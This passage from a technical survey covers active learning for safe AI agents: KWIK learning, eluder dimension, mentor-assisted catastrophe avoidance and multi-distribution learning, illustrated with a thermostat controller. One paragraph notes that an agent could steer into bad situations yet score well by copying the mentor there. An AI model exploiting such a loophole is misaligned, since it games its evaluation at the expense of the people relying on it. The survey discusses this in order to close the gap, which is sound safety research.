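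Balcan and colleagues measure this loss of coverage with a version of the disagreement coefficient. They take the hypotheses within distance r of the true hypothesis under the old distribution, find the probability that an input from the new distribution is one on which those hypotheses disagree, and divide it by r. For thresholds, the result is at most 2λ if no set of inputs is more than λ times as likely under the new distribution as under the old. They also derive bounds for half-spaces when both distributions are log-concave, and when the new distribution has heavier tails.

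### Questions in any order

*KWIK learning*, short for "knows what it knows", dates from 2008 and doesn't assume that inputs come from a distribution. Inputs may arrive in any order, even one that an opponent chooses. For each input, the learner must either predict accurately or say "I don't know", in which case it receives the answer. It may violate this requirement only with a small probability δ. We judge it by how often it says "I don't know".

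If one of N deterministic candidates is right, the learner says "I don't know" at most N − 1 times. It says this only when the remaining candidates disagree, so each answer it receives eliminates at least one of them.

A learner that is allowed to make mistakes can do much better. If it always follows the majority of the remaining candidates and finds out whenever it was wrong, each mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates. With a thousand candidates, it makes at most nine mistakes, while a KWIK learner may need 999 questions. Nine mistakes may be acceptable when the agent is choosing room temperatures, but not if one of them could burst the pipes.

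If the reward is a weighted sum of k features and the human can state each reward exactly as a number, the learner needs at most k questions. Suppose an outcome with one hour of comfort and one kilowatt-hour of energy is worth 3 points, and an outcome with one hour and two kilowatt-hours is worth 1. Then energy costs 2 points per kilowatt-hour and comfort is worth 5 points per hour, so the learner can calculate the value of every other combination. In general, the learner has to ask only when the new outcome's features are not a weighted sum of the features of earlier outcomes, which can happen at most k times. Yes-or-no comparisons give no such bound, because each one only limits the weights to a range.

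The bound for linear rewards also fails if the true reward is only approximately linear. In the example, ten hours of comfort with no energy use equals 20 times the first outcome minus 10 times the second, so its estimated reward is 50 points. If each of the two answers can differ from the linear rule by 0.1 points, that estimate can be off by 3 points.

This gets worse with more features. Suppose there are 100 features, each situation is a point on a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the true reward is always within D of some linear rule. A hundred well-chosen answers are enough to predict every other reward to within 11D. To guarantee 3D in the same way, the learner must be able to write every situation as a weighted sum of situations it has already asked about, with the absolute values of the weights adding up to at most 2. That takes more than 100,000 answers, and the number grows exponentially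 with the number of features, as Taylor and colleagues warned.

*Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) extends KWIK learning to cases where no candidate is exactly right. They found that learning can then be substantially slower, even on simple problems. So if we don't assume that new situations will resemble those the agent asked about, it matters more that the list of candidates includes the right one.

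### How long an agent can keep being surprised

For yes-or-no rules, the eluder dimension from the previous section is the most questions a KWIK learner can need to ask when inputs arrive in the worst order. These inputs form an *eluder sequence*, in which each input is still undecided after the answers to all the earlier ones.

Each input in a star stays undecided even if the learner knows the labels of all the others, which is a stricter condition than an eluder sequence has to meet. Every star is therefore an eluder sequence, whatever order its inputs arrive in, so the eluder dimension is at least as large as the star number.

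Hanneke proved in 2024 that the eluder dimension for N candidates is between log₂(N) and N − 1. The upper bound is the KWIK bound again. The lower bound holds because, if each question is an input on which the remaining candidates disagree and each answer is one that keeps at least half of them, the questions can continue for at least log₂(N) rounds. For any list of 16 candidates, the longest possible run of questions is therefore between 4 and 15.

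He also showed that every infinite class has an infinite eluder sequence. If the agent's list contains infinitely many yes-or-no rules, such as every possible temperature limit, any fixed number of questions will be too few for some order of inputs.

An agent that improves its plan in small steps can produce a bad order by itself, without an opponent. If the controller knows that 22 degrees is fine and lowers the temperature by 0.01 degrees a day to save energy, it has to ask every day, as in the steadily warming spring. Getting down to the occupant's limit of 20 degrees takes about 200 questions, while a binary search between 20 and 22 degrees would take eight. The controller should therefore decide what to ask separately from what to do, and ask about temperatures well below the one it currently uses.

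When the human gives numerical rewards, the number of questions can be finite again, because the learner can ignore differences smaller than some tolerance ε. Hanneke shows that eluder sequences then have a maximum length if a finite set of functions can approximate every function in the class to well within ε at every input. Linear rewards with bounded features and weights meet this condition.

### Asking before a mistake that cannot be undone

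So far the human has only judged situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) describes a setting where the human is a *mentor* who shows what they would do in the agent's place. At each step, the agent either acts alone or asks the mentor. Each action has some chance of causing a catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the agent never observes these chances. The agent should avoid catastrophe almost as reliably as the mentor would, while the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

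In general this is impossible, even if similar situations carry similar risks. Imagine a million steps, with situations spread evenly over a scale divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions, chosen by coin toss, is completely safe. The other causes a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 40,000 on average. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it can expect to take about 450,000 wrong actions. If it takes that many, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would be certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of steps grows if the share of steps on which it asks falls to zero.

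Both goals become achievable if the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, in which case situations may come in any order, or a finite VC dimension, in which case no region of situations may become too likely. This limit on likelihood is like the limit λ on how far the distribution can shift. The agent must also be able to rely on *local generalization*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation is almost as safe as taking the mentor's action in the current one.

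The agent asks the mentor at random with a small probability and uses the answers to favour the policies that match the mentor, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks when it is about to take an action that the mentor has not chosen in a similar situation, which limits how dangerous each mistake can be. Unlike CAL, the agent asks about an unfamiliar situation even if all its candidate policies agree.

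The number of questions depends heavily on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation. Over T steps, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the share of steps with a question falls like T^(−1/(4n+2)):

| Measurements n | Share of steps with a question | Steps until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/6) | 10⁶ |
| 2 | T^(−1/10) | 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | T^(−1/42) | 10⁴² |

With ten measurements, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will stop needing the mentor within any realistic time. It does show that, under these assumptions, an agent can avoid catastrophe and still eventually ask the mentor less often.

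This model rewards only caution, and it compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of situations. An agent could therefore steer into a bad situation and still score well by acting there as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removes both restrictions. Its agent has to earn reward, its actions determine what happens next, and nobody resets it after a mistake. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so the comparison includes any reward the agent loses by getting into a bad situation.

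They illustrate the need for help with two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that can learn only by trying them has to guess. With a mentor and local generalization, they prove that the average loss of reward per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question both go to zero, even with infinitely many possible situations. This result comes closest to covering an agent that chooses its own situations. But progress is again slow when there are many measurements. With n measurements, the bound on the average loss after T steps falls like T^(−1/(2n+2)), so with ten measurements, halving the bound takes about four million times as many steps.

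### Preparing for several distributions at once

If the designers can list the conditions the agent may face, they can require it to do well in all of them. In Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning*, the learner can draw unlabelled inputs from each of k distributions. It must find one hypothesis whose worst error over all k is within ε of the lowest achievable. When some hypothesis is right on all of them, the number of labels is on the order of

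θ_max·(d + k)·log(1/ε),

where θ_max is the largest disagreement coefficient among the k distributions, and smaller logarithmic factors are left out. An earlier bound from 2023 had k·d in place of d + k. With d = 10, twenty distributions, θ_max = 2 and ε = 0.01, this reduces the figure from about 1,800 labels to about 280. Zhang and Zhou prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in general.

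A class with a finite star number s also has a proven bound of s·log(1/ε), without the factor of k. A controller learning a single temperature limit can therefore prepare for twenty climates with hardly more questions than for one.

Learning over several distributions takes many more labels when there is noise. The bound gains a factor of ν²/ε², as it does for a single distribution, and a separate term of kν/ε². In the same example with ν = 0.05, the separate term is 10,000 labels and the rest of the bound is about 1,800. Passive learning needs about 18,000. Zhang and Zhou prove that a learner that must output a hypothesis from H can't avoid the separate term.

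To see why, suppose that rule A makes more mistakes in winter and rule B makes more in summer. Which rule has the lower error in its worse season depends partly on the mistakes both make. So the learner can no longer save labels by ignoring the inputs on which the two rules agree, as it did with a single distribution.

An agent with a short list of candidate reward functions could use this method to prepare for the situations its own optimisation would create. It would simulate pursuing each candidate and treat the resulting situations as one of the k distributions. The controller that settled on 19.8 degrees would then have been tested on winters spent at 19.8 degrees, where its rule is wrong every day, and would have had to correct the limit before taking over the heating. The guarantee covers only the k distributions, so it fails if the simulator leaves out something that matters, such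 as the dry air.
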